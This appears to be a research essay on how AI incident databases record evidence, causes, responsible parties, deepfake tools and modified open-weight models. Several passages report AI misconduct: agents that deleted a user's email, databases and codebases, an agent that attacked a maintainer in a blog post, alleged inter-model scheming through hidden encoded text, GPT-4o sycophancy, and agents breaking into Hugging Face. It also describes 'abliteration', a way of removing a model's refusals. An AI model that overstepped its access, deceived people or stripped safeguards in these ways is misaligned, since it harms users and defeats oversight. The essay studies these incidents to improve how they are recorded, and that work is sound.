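| 0–1 | Irrelevant, or clearly an ordinary error, a joke or misuse | Excluded |
| 2 | A claim without evidence | Excluded |
| 3–4 | Some evidence, but ambiguous or incomplete | Excluded |
| 5 | Clear evidence, and scheming-related behavior is the likelier explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behavior minor or the source doubtful | 516 |
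| 6 | Strong evidence of behavior limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of significant misalignment or notable covertness | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, covert and strategic behavior | 0 |

Raising the threshold to 6 would reduce the number of incidents from 698 to 182, because 74 percent have the lowest score that counts. The scale also combines the quality of the evidence with the severity of the behavior, so a minor lapse can't score far above 6 even if it is perfectly documented. The one incident that scored 8 was both severe and well documented. An agent attacked a software maintainer in a blog post, the maintainer wrote his own account, and the agent's owner shared its system prompt.

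Shaffer Shane and colleagues list four ways a report could mislead them: a doctored screenshot, a false or exaggerated description by the user, an ordinary error that looks like scheming, and an experiment that looks like real use. Their main defense against all four is the scoring prompt, which instructs the model to mark down jokes, promotions and unclear context and to choose the lower score when in doubt. They also researched the background of some incidents by hand, and suggest contacting the people who posted as a further step. The scoring therefore tests whether a post is plausible, so a careful forgery would pass. Their rule gives a 0 to any post without a transcript, but they acknowledge that one of their examples, about malicious software packages, had none.

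Removing duplicates took three stages. Software first grouped posts with similar wording into 809 clusters. It then merged clusters with at least slightly similar wording if they involved the same product and the same type of action within 60 days, leaving 690. Finally, the researchers reviewed every cluster of three or more posts and made corrections that added eight incidents. The largest cluster had 112 posts about one agent that deleted a user's email.

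At least one of the corrections looks wrong. The researchers split five posts about Replit, a coding tool, into five incidents, but by their own description, two of the posts concern the same deleted database, two concern the same wiped codebase, and the fifth lists several agents' mistakes. This has little effect on the total of 698 incidents, but the researchers did not review pairs of posts.

To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa with squared penalties, was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against the experts' consensus, the highest of nine models, and was also the most consistent over three repeated runs. This does not show that the model is a better judge than a person, because a consensus averages out some of each expert's quirks and is therefore easier to agree with than a single colleague. Choosing the best of nine models on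 the same 52 posts also inflates the top score. The researchers selected the posts to include every type of behavior they had identified, so the sample does not represent the screened posts, fewer than 1 in 200 of which qualified as credible.

The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while screened posts rose only 1.7-fold. So more talk about scheming can't easily explain the whole rise. But several popular agent tools came out in that period, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use or better-documented reports could have caused it, as could a change in the models. Like AIID's counts, these figures are not rates.

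### The Loss of Control Observatory since March

The Centre now tracks these incidents through its Loss of Control Observatory. It recorded more than 300 in July 2026, almost double the June figure, according to findings shared with The Guardian and reported in The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). Daily News' unsigned summary, *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, gives 306 for July, up 93.67 percent from June, which would put June at about 158.

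July's "record" of 306 incidents, about 10 a day, roughly matches an earlier rate, as the study had already counted 319 in the 32 days to March 12. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, describes a peak in March, a fall over the next few months and then the July surge, so part of the doubling is a recovery from a low June.

The total for 2026 had passed 1,600 by late August. Most of that year's reports came from software developers, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), so the figures are of little use for judging companion chatbots or medical advice. AIID has far fewer records, with 148 new incidents added for May, June and July combined, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). The OECD's monitor recorded the July announcement as a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises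 Safety Concerns* (2026), which represents more than 300 reported events.

### A field for the strength of the evidence

The "known" and "potential" labels in GMF are a simple evidence grade for technical causes, and Paeth and colleagues point out that editors can raise or lower them as more information arrives. What a system said or did needs a similar field, separate from severity, and two values are too few for it. These would work:

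| Grade | Definition |
|---|---|
| A: confirmed | A complete log that someone other than its holder has checked |
| B: documented | A log published by its holder, a court exhibit copied from one, or a record on a third party's server |
| C: partly verified | A share link that the coder opened and archived, or a recording of the whole session, with some context missing |
| D: unverified record | A screenshot, short clip or pasted text whose origin nobody has confirmed |
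| E: claim only | A recollection, allegation or paraphrase with no record behind it |
| X: contradicted | Specific evidence that the record is false or misleading |
| Not assessed | Nobody has checked |

The coder should grade each claim in an incident separately. In the pharmacy case, the newspaper's paraphrase of the advice gets an E, while hospital records might document the injury very well. If the company acknowledges the output, the grade for the advice can rise to B, because companies rarely have a reason to admit to something their product didn't do. Results from attempts to reproduce the output belong in a separate field, since they concern what the system can do rather than what it did in the incident.

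*Scheming in the wild* includes a screenshot that is a good test case for checking evidence. In Claude's app, a second model summarizes Claude's reasoning for users. In the screenshot, the second model appears to refuse to do this because the reasoning contains text hidden in hex code and special Unicode characters. Shaffer Shane and colleagues caption it "an example of inter-model scheming" but say that they cannot verify it. The screenshot doesn't show the user's prompt, the original reasoning or the model version.

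The claim that the app displayed this text gets a D. The claim that Claude tried to deceive the second model gets an E, because the reasoning itself is missing. The user might have pasted encoded text into the prompt, and Claude might have repeated it while thinking. A coder could test this by pasting encoded text into 60 new conversations. If the same refusal appeared, the screenshot would be more credible and the claim of deception less so. Anthropic's log of the conversation, if it still exists, would show where the hidden text came from, and publishing it could raise the first claim to a B.

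## Dividing causes among developer, application builder, deployer and user

Suppose the pharmacy chain admits that its assistant told the customer to double her dose. The coder has good evidence of the advice but still doesn't know whose work led to it. One company trained the model, a software firm built the assistant, and the pharmacy supplied the leaflets. AIID has fields for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and the harmed parties, but none for the source of the error.

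### Where the party fields blur

Incident 706 in the AI Incident Database involves scammers who used AI to impersonate small businesses. The database's *unknown ai developers* page, which lists parties with incidents in common, lists OpenAI as the developer, "scammers" as the deployer, and small businesses and their customers as the harmed parties. These entries don't show whether the scammers used ChatGPT or another firm's product built on an OpenAI model. If another firm was involved, it may have been in the best position to stop the scammers, and it would be listed in the same database field as OpenAI.

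The deployer field is just as broad. The pharmacy and its customer would both qualify, although only the pharmacy could have switched the assistant off. AIID's entity pages don't make this distinction either. Atherton and McGregor warn that these pages connect any two parties that appear in the same incident, and that readers should not infer ownership, partnership or control from this.

*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compares AIID's fields with AIAAIC's and finds that neither database recorded the version of the application or the cause of the incident. The paper also objects to an AIAAIC entry about smog from gas turbines at an xAI data center, because the event involved an AI company but no AI application produced the smog. Its proposed replacement schema has 30 fields, including version, severity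 and cause, but it still has one field for the developer and one for the deployer, so it would handle the pharmacy's supply chain no better than AIID does.

### A field for each layer

The fields below separate the roles. The last column assumes that the software firm has disclosed how it built the assistant.

| Field | What the coder enters | Pharmacy case |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact model, with a version number or the date of use | A general-purpose language model, version of March 3 |
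| Model developer | Whoever trained the model | An AI company |
| Provider | Whoever ran the model and would hold its logs | A cloud company |
| Application and builder | The finished product and whoever assembled it | The pharmacy assistant; the software firm |
| System prompt author | Whoever wrote the standing instructions | The software firm, with a paragraph by the pharmacy |
| Tool supplier | Whoever supplied a tool or data source that the model used | A stock-lookup vendor; the pharmacy, for the leaflets |
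| Deployment surface | The channel through which the user reached the model | Chat window on the pharmacy's website |
| Deployer | Whoever put the product to use in this setting | The pharmacy chain |
| User | Whoever gave the system its task | The customer |

One organization often fills several of these roles. When someone uses ChatGPT directly, OpenAI is the model developer, the application builder and the author of the system prompt. The coder should enter OpenAI in all three fields, because an empty field would look like missing information. Many news stories name only the product, and the coding scheme needs separate values for cases in which nobody can identify the model.

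The author of the system prompt needs to be coded separately because who writes it depends on how the model is deployed. Builders who use a model through an API write their own system prompts, so the same model can behave quite differently in two products.

### From parties to causes

Explaining an incident requires tracing its causes as well as listing the parties involved. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a way to trace these causes, adapted from accident investigation. In aviation, investigators start with a pilot's mistake and work back through cockpit conditions and supervision to the airline's own practices. The paper divides the causes of an agent's failure into three groups, and much of its framework also applies to ordinary chatbots.

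System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training and feedback data, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffold. Contextual factors are specific to one use. They can be a vague or contradictory task, a tool that fails or gives the agent more access than it needs, or information that is missing, false or malicious. System and contextual factors cause cognitive errors, which are the visible flaws in what the agent did.

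The framework has four types of cognitive error, which the researchers illustrate with a coding assistant that adds payments to a website:

- Observation: the assistant overlooks code that already exists and plans to write it again.
- Understanding: it misses that a subscription means charging the customer repeatedly.
- Decision-making: it builds its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one is available.
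- Action execution: it leaves out the code that handles errors.

These labels describe behavior, and the researchers don't assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

An investigator can start with the error, since it is closest to the harm, and treat each possible earlier factor as a hypothesis. If the pharmacy assistant ignored the leaflet's warning, the scaffold might have cut the warning off, the pharmacy might have uploaded a leaflet without one, or training might have made the model inclined to give short, confident answers. The investigator can test each hypothesis with different records. The table condenses Ezell and colleagues' list of the information investigators need, and its last column estimates what a coder will have when there has been no lawsuit or detailed company disclosure.

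| Record | Factors it can test | What a coder usually gets from the news |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | System | Nothing, unless someone leaks or publishes it |
| User's prompts | Contextual | Excerpts that the user chose |
| Web pages, files and other material the model read | Contextual | Very little |
| Scaffold logs | System | Nothing |
| Reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working out an answer) | All three | An occasional excerpt |
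| Responses and actions | All three | Excerpts, often as screenshots |
| Timestamps and identifiers | All three | An approximate date |
| System documents and change logs | System | Public documentation; sometimes a company statement |
| Scaffold code and other internal files | System | Nothing, unless the code is public |
| Exact settings, and access for re-running the system | All three, mainly through reconstruction | A product name |
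| Tool records: version, permitted actions, access requirements, stored data, state, errors | Contextual | The tool's name at most |

A coder working from news reports can therefore often describe the error but can rarely trace its source. Ezell and colleagues give the example of Luda, a Korean chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities. AIID attributes the remarks to "distributional bias", roughly a skew in the data. Fuller records of such a case could show whether the developer's instructions to its human raters had introduced the bias. EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, had detailed public advisories, but Ezell and colleagues still could not establish whether the model had failed to recognize a malicious instruction or had recognized it and complied.

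The records may also disappear before anyone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies, and not at all under agreements with some business customers. A lawsuit filed six months after an injury could easily come after the records were deleted. Reasoning traces can also mislead, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer.

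The framework's groups overlap, and Ezell and colleagues advise placing a factor wherever it best helps people find a remedy. This suits investigators better than coders, because two coders with different remedies in mind would classify the same fact differently. A database could avoid this with a fixed rule, such as treating anything set before the session and shared by all users as a system factor.

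### A training change and a prompt change

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and the model's answers became, in the company's words, "overly flattering or agreeable". People outside OpenAI could see the flattery but not its cause. Either new training or a new system prompt could have produced it, so a careful coder would have marked both as possible.

OpenAI later suggested that the cause was a set of changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. It wrote that these changes had looked beneficial individually but "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". The coder should then raise training and feedback to "probable", but not to "confirmed", because OpenAI itself was unsure. "Memory" could refer to training or to a part of the scaffold that adds saved notes to the input, so the scaffold remains a possible cause.

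Users may have contributed too, because people often give good ratings to answers that agree with them. But OpenAI decided how to use those ratings, so the cause should be coded as feedback data, with OpenAI as the party that could have changed it.

A month later, in May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in conversations about other subjects. xAI then stated that someone had modified the system prompt, and that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The coder should enter the system prompt as the cause, with xAI as its author, and remove any earlier entry for slanted training data.

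xAI's explanation, as Ezell and colleagues quote it, doesn't account for everything. An instruction about one political topic need not affect a conversation about something else. Either the new text failed to say when it applied, or the model applied it too widely, which would be an error of decision-making. That second cause deserves a "possible".

| | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Grok, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
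| What outsiders saw | Excessive flattery | A political topic in unrelated conversations |
| Reasonable first coding | Training: possible. System prompt: possible | Training: possible. System prompt: possible |
| Coding after the company's account | Training and feedback: probable. Scaffold (memory): possible | System prompt: confirmed by the company. Model applied it too widely: possible |
| Model version | New version under the same name | Unchanged |
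| System prompt author | OpenAI | xAI |
| What a fix involves | Restoring the earlier model or training it again | Editing the text |

AIID's developer field would hold the same name before and after each company gave its account. Only the cause and version fields would change. Without them, the two cases would look much alike, since in both a large company's chatbot suddenly behaved oddly. This comparison leaves aside whether GPT-4o's flattery harmed anyone. Under AIID's rules, the flattery alone would probably not qualify as an incident.

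A company can tell whether a new model or a new prompt caused a behavior by testing all four combinations of the old and new models and prompts. The new model is the cause if the behavior appears when it runs with both prompts, and the new prompt is the cause if the behavior appears when it is used with both models. If the behavior appears only when the new model and new prompt are combined, the coder should enter both causes. Outsiders can seldom run this test because they lack the prompts and often the old model, but they can compare the model's behavior across deployments. Odd behavior in one app, when the same model behaves normally elsewhere, points to the prompt or the scaffold.

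### Who gets named and who reports

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (Hadan, Hadi Mogavi et al., 2025) examined causes and responsible parties across a larger set of cases. It used AIAAIC entries dated 2023 or 2024 that had a privacy or ethics label. Two researchers coded the entries independently in weekly batches and met to settle disagreements. The final set contained 202 incidents, each of which could have several causes.

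| Cause | Incidents | Share of 202 |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations' policies and practices | 117 | 58% |
| People's actions or misunderstandings | 69 | 34% |
| Technical faults in the AI | 25 | 12% |
| Developers' design decisions | 10 | 5% |
| Governments | 8 | 4% |
| No cause given | 15 | 7% |

The most common specific cause was a lack of informed consent or transparency (81 incidents), followed by deliberate abuse of AI tools (54). The researchers named developer companies and their partners as responsible in 67 incidents, AI adopters (organizations and government bodies) in 58, and malicious users in 51.

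The low count for technical causes partly reflects who was in a position to report. News media, legal authorities, researchers and other outside investigators disclosed 108 of the incidents, victims or members of the public disclosed 76, and AI developer companies disclosed six. Outsiders can't see a fault in a scaffold the way they can see that a company used people's photographs without asking, so the low count doesn't show that technical faults rarely matter.

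The percentages also depend on which incidents were sampled. Missing consent is bound to rank high among privacy and ethics cases, so readers can infer little from the percentages about bad medical advice or destructive agents. The labels also missed many relevant cases. Hadan and colleagues checked 20 entries without the privacy or ethics label and found that 12 met their definitions, although they saw the same themes in those entries as in the rest.

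Their scheme also lists "AI algorithm" as the responsible entity in 14 incidents, which puts a layer of the system into a field meant for parties. Knowing that the model produced the error is useful, but readers of this field want to know who trained the model and who chose it for the job.

### One cause or several

A field that allows one cause per incident is easy to count because the shares add up to 100 percent. It works reasonably well when one factor dominates, as the prompt did in the Grok case. In the pharmacy case, the coder would have to choose among the leaflet, the scaffold and the model. They would probably pick whichever one the newspaper mentioned, so the choice would reflect the reporting more than the event.

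A field that allows several causes has the opposite weakness, since coders can list everything that might have gone wrong, as they often seem to have done with GMF. Hadan and colleagues used broader categories and assigned fewer causes per incident. They recorded 229 entries in the five main categories for the 187 incidents with a stated cause, or about 1.2 each.

To decide whether to admit an incident, AIID asks whether the harm would probably have happened without the AI system. The coder can keep the list of factors short by asking the same question about each one, for example whether the assistant would still have advised a double dose without the cut in the leaflet. Paeth and colleagues point out that such questions may be unanswerable because they concern events that never took place. Nearly every incident also has background conditions that pass the test, such as the customer's decision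 to visit the website. It makes sense to enter only factors that departed from what people could reasonably expect and that some party could have changed.

The test fails when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose the leaflet gave the wrong dose and the model had also learned the wrong dose in training. Correcting only one fault would not have changed the advice, so under the test neither would count as a cause. The coder should then imagine both faults corrected, and record both as causes if the harm would not have occurred.

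Each factor also needs a confidence marker. GMF's two labels don't let a coder record that someone checked a suspected cause and ruled it out. Five values would be enough: confirmed, probable, possible, ruled out and not assessed. The pharmacy case might look like this after the software firm releases its logs:

| Contributing factor | Layer | Who could have changed it | Confidence and evidence |
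|---|---|---|---|
| The scaffold cut the warning off the leaflet | Scaffold | Software firm | Confirmed: the log shows the shortened text |
| The leaflet was out of date | Information | Pharmacy | Probable: the pharmacy says so, but nobody has a copy |
| The model gave a dose without enough information | Model | Model developer | Possible: nobody has tested it with the full leaflet |
| The customer mistyped the drug's name | User's input | Customer | Ruled out: the log shows the right name |

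Anyone counting causes can then give a range. If the system prompt is a confirmed cause of 20 out of 100 incidents and a probable or possible cause of another 30, system prompts contributed to between 20 and 50 of them. The upper limit holds only if the coders considered the prompt in all 100 incidents, meaning that none is marked "not assessed" for that cause.

Recording several causes for an incident, with a marker, seems clearly better than recording only one. Database maintainers who need a simple chart can add a "main cause" field and leave it empty unless one confirmed cause outweighs the rest.

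### Cause and blame

A causal entry means that the harm would probably not have happened without the factor. It doesn't mean that anyone did wrong. If the customer had mistyped her drug's name, she would have contributed to her own injury, but few people would blame her. A court could also hold the pharmacy liable for a fault in the software firm's scaffold, depending on the law and their contract. Atherton and McGregor likewise tell editors that "implicated" does not mean that the developer acted unlawfully or that anyone has proved a defect.

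Hadan and colleagues list "legal non-compliance" (32 incidents) and "poor business ethics" (22) as causes, but both are judgments about conduct. When a company collects images of people's faces without their consent, the collection causes the harm. Whether the collection was illegal depends on the country, so a coder who enters illegality as the cause will assign different causes to the same act in different places.

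Judgments of this kind belong in a separate field, which should record who made the finding, against whom and when. A court ruling, a regulator's decision, a company's admission and a plaintiff's allegation should each have their own value. The field could follow AIID's rules for wording titles, under which editors state a formal finding directly but still call the wrongdoing "alleged" after a settlement in which nobody admitted it. In the Grok case, whether the person who edited the prompt had permission would greatly affect blame but wouldn't change the causal entry.

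A separate field should also record what happened to the responsible party afterwards. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of 962 AIID incidents, found that an identifiable responsible party does not necessarily bring more accountability. In Hadan and colleagues' sample, 74 of the 202 incidents led to a sanction or correction, such as a fine, a lawsuit or a restriction on the system. Developers took their own corrective measures in 20.

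## Unknown tools and modified open-weight models

In the pharmacy case, the software firm can look up which model it used, but when a deepfake (an AI-generated or AI-altered image, recording or video) circulates online, there may be nobody to ask which tool made it. Roughly half of the incidents in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* involve generated video, voices or images, so up to half of reported incidents could have this problem, although some of those reports do name the tool. Scammers have good reason to hide the tool, however, and in an older edition of the tracker, 329 of the 426 incidents under "malicious actors" were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

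Open-weight models pose a different problem because anyone can download and alter their parameters. The coder may know the model's name, but the version that caused the harm may behave very differently from the one its developer released.

### What can identify the tool

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Content credentials (signed data attached to a file about its origin and edits) | Which program or company signed the file, and which edits it recorded | Files without credentials; a screenshot or a new upload often removes them |
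| Watermark (a hidden signal that a generator adds to its output) | That a particular company's generator made or altered the file | Files without one; outsiders may need the company's own software to read it |
| Detector score | How much the file resembles fakes the detector has learned from | Usually the tool; often whether the file is fake at all |
| Statement by the platform where the file spread | The account, the upload time and any label | The tool, unless the platform runs the generator itself |
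| Statement by the generator's provider | Whether an account on its service produced the file | Files made with anything else |

Credentials and watermarks are informative only when they are present. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fit for Purpose?* that labeling schemes could falsely reassure people that unmarked media is trustworthy. A coder can make a similar mistake by treating a missing watermark as evidence that the tool was an open-weight model.

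Often only a provider's statement can establish which model was used. After AI agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face did not know whether the attacker had used "a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one", as CyberScoop reported. OpenAI later confirmed that the models were its own. A coder who had reasoned that only a model without safeguards would attack a company might have wrongly recorded an open-weight model.

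### How often detectors are wrong

Detectors do much worse on media that people have shared than on laboratory fakes. In the first published tests on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of media from social networks, three open-source detectors were 61 to 69 percent accurate and the best commercial one was 82 percent accurate. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, raised one of the open-source methods to 81 percent by choosing better training settings, so some of the gap was due to poor tuning.

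Lin and colleagues tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos about politics, and ran the commercial tools in September 2025. Accuracy is a misleading measure because most of the items were fake. Their figures imply that 141 of the videos were fake, so a program that called every video fake would be 81.5 percent accurate, which is higher than any of the three commercial video tools scored.

The two kinds of error are more useful to a coder. The counts below are worked out from the published percentages.

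| Tool | Media | Fakes missed | Real items called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender | Images | 11 of 199 (6%) | 4 of 32 (13%) |
| AI or Not | Images | 24 of 200 (12%) | 1 of 32 (3%) |
| AI or Not | Videos | 24 of 141 (17%) | 19 of 32 (59%) |
| Hive Moderation | Videos | 93 of 141 (66%) | 3 of 32 (9%) |
| GPT-5 (a general chatbot model) | Videos | 52 of 141 (37%) | 2 of 32 (6%) |

Lin and colleagues describe Hive's 66 percent as a tendency to call real videos fake, but the accuracy they report for Hive is possible only if its errors were fake videos that it labeled real.

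These rates determine how far a "fake" verdict should change the coder's mind:

odds after = odds before × (share of fakes flagged / share of real items flagged)

For Reality Defender on images, the ratio is 94.5/12.5, or about 7.6. A coder who thought an image equally likely to be real or fake should, after a "fake" verdict, put the chance that it is fake at about 88 percent. For AI or Not on videos, the ratio is only 1.4, so the same coder should put the chance at 58 percent. These ratios are rough because each set has only 32 real items.

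Videos from newer generators may be even harder to detect. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), researchers tested seven detectors, each set to flag 5 percent of real videos. On average, the detectors caught 6.0 to 7.5 percent of videos from open-source generators and 2.8 to 6.4 percent of those from closed ones, compared with the 5 percent that random flagging at the same rate would catch.

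Image quality also affects detection, although the evidence is mixed. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a benchmark in which simple quality changes defeated most open-source detectors. Lin and colleagues found that extra blurring and compression made little difference, possibly because social networks had already degraded the files. The coder should therefore test the earliest copy available and record the detector, its version and the date. A detector score alone doesn't establish that someone used AI.

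### Rules for "unknown", "suspected" and "unconfirmed"

The AI Incident Database (AIID) usually enters a generic class in the developer field when the tool is unknown. Its *Deepfake technology developers* page lists many such incidents, but the editors have also used "synthetic audio generation technology developers" and the same phrase with "video" or "media" in place of "audio". Other pages are titled *Unknown deepfake technology creators* and *Unnamed deepfake technology developers*. Anyone counting incidents with an unidentified tool has to find and merge at least six labels.

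It would be simpler to leave the developer's name empty and record the state of knowledge in a separate field:

| Value | When to use it | In counts by developer |
|---|---|---|
| Identified | The provider confirms it, the file has valid credentials or a watermark, or investigators found the tool on the maker's device | Count it |
| Suspected | Someone with specific knowledge of the case names a tool, but nobody has confirmed it | Upper limit only |
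| Unknown | Good evidence shows AI use, and the coder searched but found no named tool | Report as a separate total |
| AI use itself unconfirmed | Nobody has established that AI made or altered the item | Leave it out |
| AI use ruled out | Specific evidence shows that the item is genuine or that someone faked it without AI | Leave it out |
| Not assessed | Nobody has looked | Report as a separate total |

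A tool coded as "suspected" needs a named source and a reason. For the fake nude images of students at Westfield High School in New Jersey, "suspected: Clothoff" would be right because AIID's description gives the Clothoff app as an alleged tool. A commentator's remark that a video "looks like" the work of a popular generator is not enough to code that generator as suspected. A tool coded as "unknown" needs the date of the last search, because a provider or a court may identify the tool later.

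The word "deepfake" in a headline shouldn't be enough to establish AI use, because journalists also apply it to cheapfakes, which people make by cropping, splicing or slowing down real footage. The OECD's monitor is weak on this point. OECD's *Deepfake Scam Causes $25 Million Loss, Prompts Security Innovation from Ethereum Co-founder* (2024) starts its explanation for the classification from the article's mention of a deepfake scam.

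Sometimes an allegation of AI use is itself the incident. Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2024) write in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* that the mere accusation of a deepfake helped facilitate a coup in Gabon. If a video alleged to be a deepfake turns out to be genuine, the coder should change "unconfirmed" to "ruled out" and keep the record, because a false allegation about AI can do damage even when no AI system produced anything.

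### Coding the artifact instead of the tool

Walker and colleagues run the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database at Purdue University, which avoids most of this difficulty. Their overview of its variables has no field for the generating tool. They code what a researcher can see in the file, in the post and in the coverage:

| Subject | Examples of what they record |
|---|---|
| Artifact | The file; image or video; deepfake or cheapfake; visible flaws such as extra fingers; any watermark or label |
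| Source and sharer | Name and type of source; the sharer's occupation and number of followers |
| Target | Name, type and any response |
| Presentation | Whether the sharer passed it off as real; whether outside sources verified it |
| Purpose | Satire, entertainment, education, reputational damage, political interference |
| Harm | The harm that the item depicts and, separately, any harm that it reportedly caused |
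| Reach | Views, likes, comments and shares |

The two harm fields keep coders from confusing what content depicts with the harm it causes. A fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon depicts violence, but the harm it caused was a dip in the US stock market.

Purpose is the least certain field, and Walker and colleagues acknowledge that coding it involves subjectivity and inference. It has still produced a useful finding. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, a Tech Policy Press article based on an analysis of the database, reports that deceptive items are only a fraction of the political deepfakes in circulation, even around elections. Counting tools could not have shown this, because the same generator can produce both jokes and smears.

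The database covers mostly American politics and left out audio at its launch, so its fields need some changes for other uses. The main change is to split "target" into the person depicted and the person deceived. In political deepfakes, the person depicted is usually the one under attack. But when scammers used a fake Taylor Swift to promote a cookware giveaway, they depicted Swift and took money from her fans. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* has a comparable field for harmed parties and reports that most of its incidents harmed people other than the system's user.

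### A deepfake fraud with an unknown tool

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, seemingly from the chief financial officer in the UK, about a "confidential transaction". A video conference followed. According to Dezeen, the fake officer asked for 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million to five bank accounts, and the fraudsters also impersonated several other colleagues. The employee discovered the fraud after contacting head office.

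Hong Kong police described the case in February without naming the firm. By May, the firm was publicly known to be Arup, as Prakash (2024) reported in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*. *British engineering giant Arup revealed as $25 million deepfake scam victim*, a repost of a CNN story, reports that a spokesperson confirmed that "fake voices and images were used" but gave no details because of the investigation.

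| Field | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI use | Established, without a published recording | Police described deepfakes; Arup confirmed fake voices and images |
| Tool | Unknown | No source names one |
| Tool developer | Empty | |
| Artifact | Video and voices in a conference call | Police and Arup |
| Persons depicted | The chief financial officer; other employees | Dezeen |
| Person deceived | An employee in Hong Kong | Dezeen |
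| Party that lost money | Arup | Prakash |
| Sharer | Unidentified fraudsters | Police |
| Purpose | Fraud | The transfers |

AIID's record, *Alleged Deepfake CFO Scam Reportedly Costs Multinational Engineering Firm Arup $25 Million*, identifies the victim. The OECD's February 2024 entry, which almost certainly concerns the same fraud, refers only to "a company". Arup confirmed three months later that it was the victim, after the OECD monitor's four-day window for adding articles had closed.

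### Why market share is a bad guess

Assigning the unknown cases to developers in proportion to their market share would bias the counts, even if the market figures were perfectly accurate.

Suppose three tools cause 100 deepfake incidents. Tool A is popular and has strong safeguards, while tool C is small and has almost none. Investigators identify the tool in 20 cases, and a researcher assigns the other 80 to the three tools in proportion to market share.

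| Tool | Market share | True incidents | Identified | Count after guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20 | 4 | 52 |
| B | 30% | 30 | 6 | 30 |
| C | 10% | 50 | 10 | 18 |

Tool A now appears to be the worst of the three, with 2.6 times its true count, and C the best. The error for each tool is:

error = unidentified cases × (market share − true share of the unidentified cases)

C actually causes 15 times as many incidents per use as A, but after the guess it appears to cause about twice as many. The guess pulls the rates together because it assumes that all tools are equally likely to do harm each time someone uses them, and the researcher was supposed to find out whether they are. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) warns that raw incident counts already mix how readily people report harm, how much they use a system,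 and how often each use does harm. Filling in the tool from market share makes the counts depend even more on how much people use each tool, although people will read them as showing how often each use does harm.

Extrapolating from the 20 identified cases is safer but still unreliable. A tool is easier to identify when a large company runs it, watermarks its output and keeps logs than when it runs on someone's laptop, so tools like A are probably overrepresented among the known cases. The data support only a range for each tool. Tool A caused between 4 and 84 of the incidents and tool C between 10 and 90, so the data are insufficient to rank them.

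### How a derivative loses its safeguards

Once a developer has published an open-weight model, it cannot recall the file, as the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains. A derivative is a model that someone has made by altering another one. Several parties may handle it before it reaches a user:

| Party | Safeguards it can provide | How they get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Base model developer | Training to refuse harmful requests; filters and account bans on its own service | The filters and bans do not come with the downloaded file |
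| Modifier, such as a fine-tuner | Further safety training | Fine-tuning, meaning extra training on selected data, can weaken refusals even by accident |
| Host of the file | Content rules, restricted access, removal | People keep copies and upload them elsewhere |
| Application builder | Standing instructions and filters | The builder may add none |
| User | Restraint | On a private computer, nobody else is watching |

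Some people deliberately remove a model's refusals through "abliteration", which adjusts the weights so that the model can no longer decline a request. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) describes a program called Heretic that does this with two lines of instructions, in as little as a few minutes. At the time, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. These figures count files, many of which may never have led to harm.

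Hosts can take files down, but they do so unevenly. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face removed one model that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, while many similar models stayed up.

### Fields for a model's lineage, with a worked case

In June 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher released a video about GPT-4chan, a language model he had fine-tuned on posts from a notoriously racist section of the message board 4chan. His bots had used it to post more than 30,000 messages there in a few days, half of them within 24 hours, according to The Gradient (2022).

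| Field | What the coder enters | GPT-4chan |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Exact name and version of the original | GPT-J 6B |
| Base model developer | Whoever trained or published it | EleutherAI |
| Modification | The method, the data and any change to safeguards | Fine-tuning on 4chan posts from 2016 to 2019; no refusal training to remove |
| Modifier | Whoever made the change | Yannic Kilcher |
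| Host | Where others could get the file, and its status | Hugging Face: restricted, then disabled after more than 1,400 downloads; copies elsewhere |
| Application, builder and deployer | As for any other system | Posting bots; Kilcher in both roles |

When someone modifies a derivative again, the coder should enter each step in order, with "unknown" for any missing step. The coder should also record the host separately from the provider, which runs the model, because a company can store a model file without running it.

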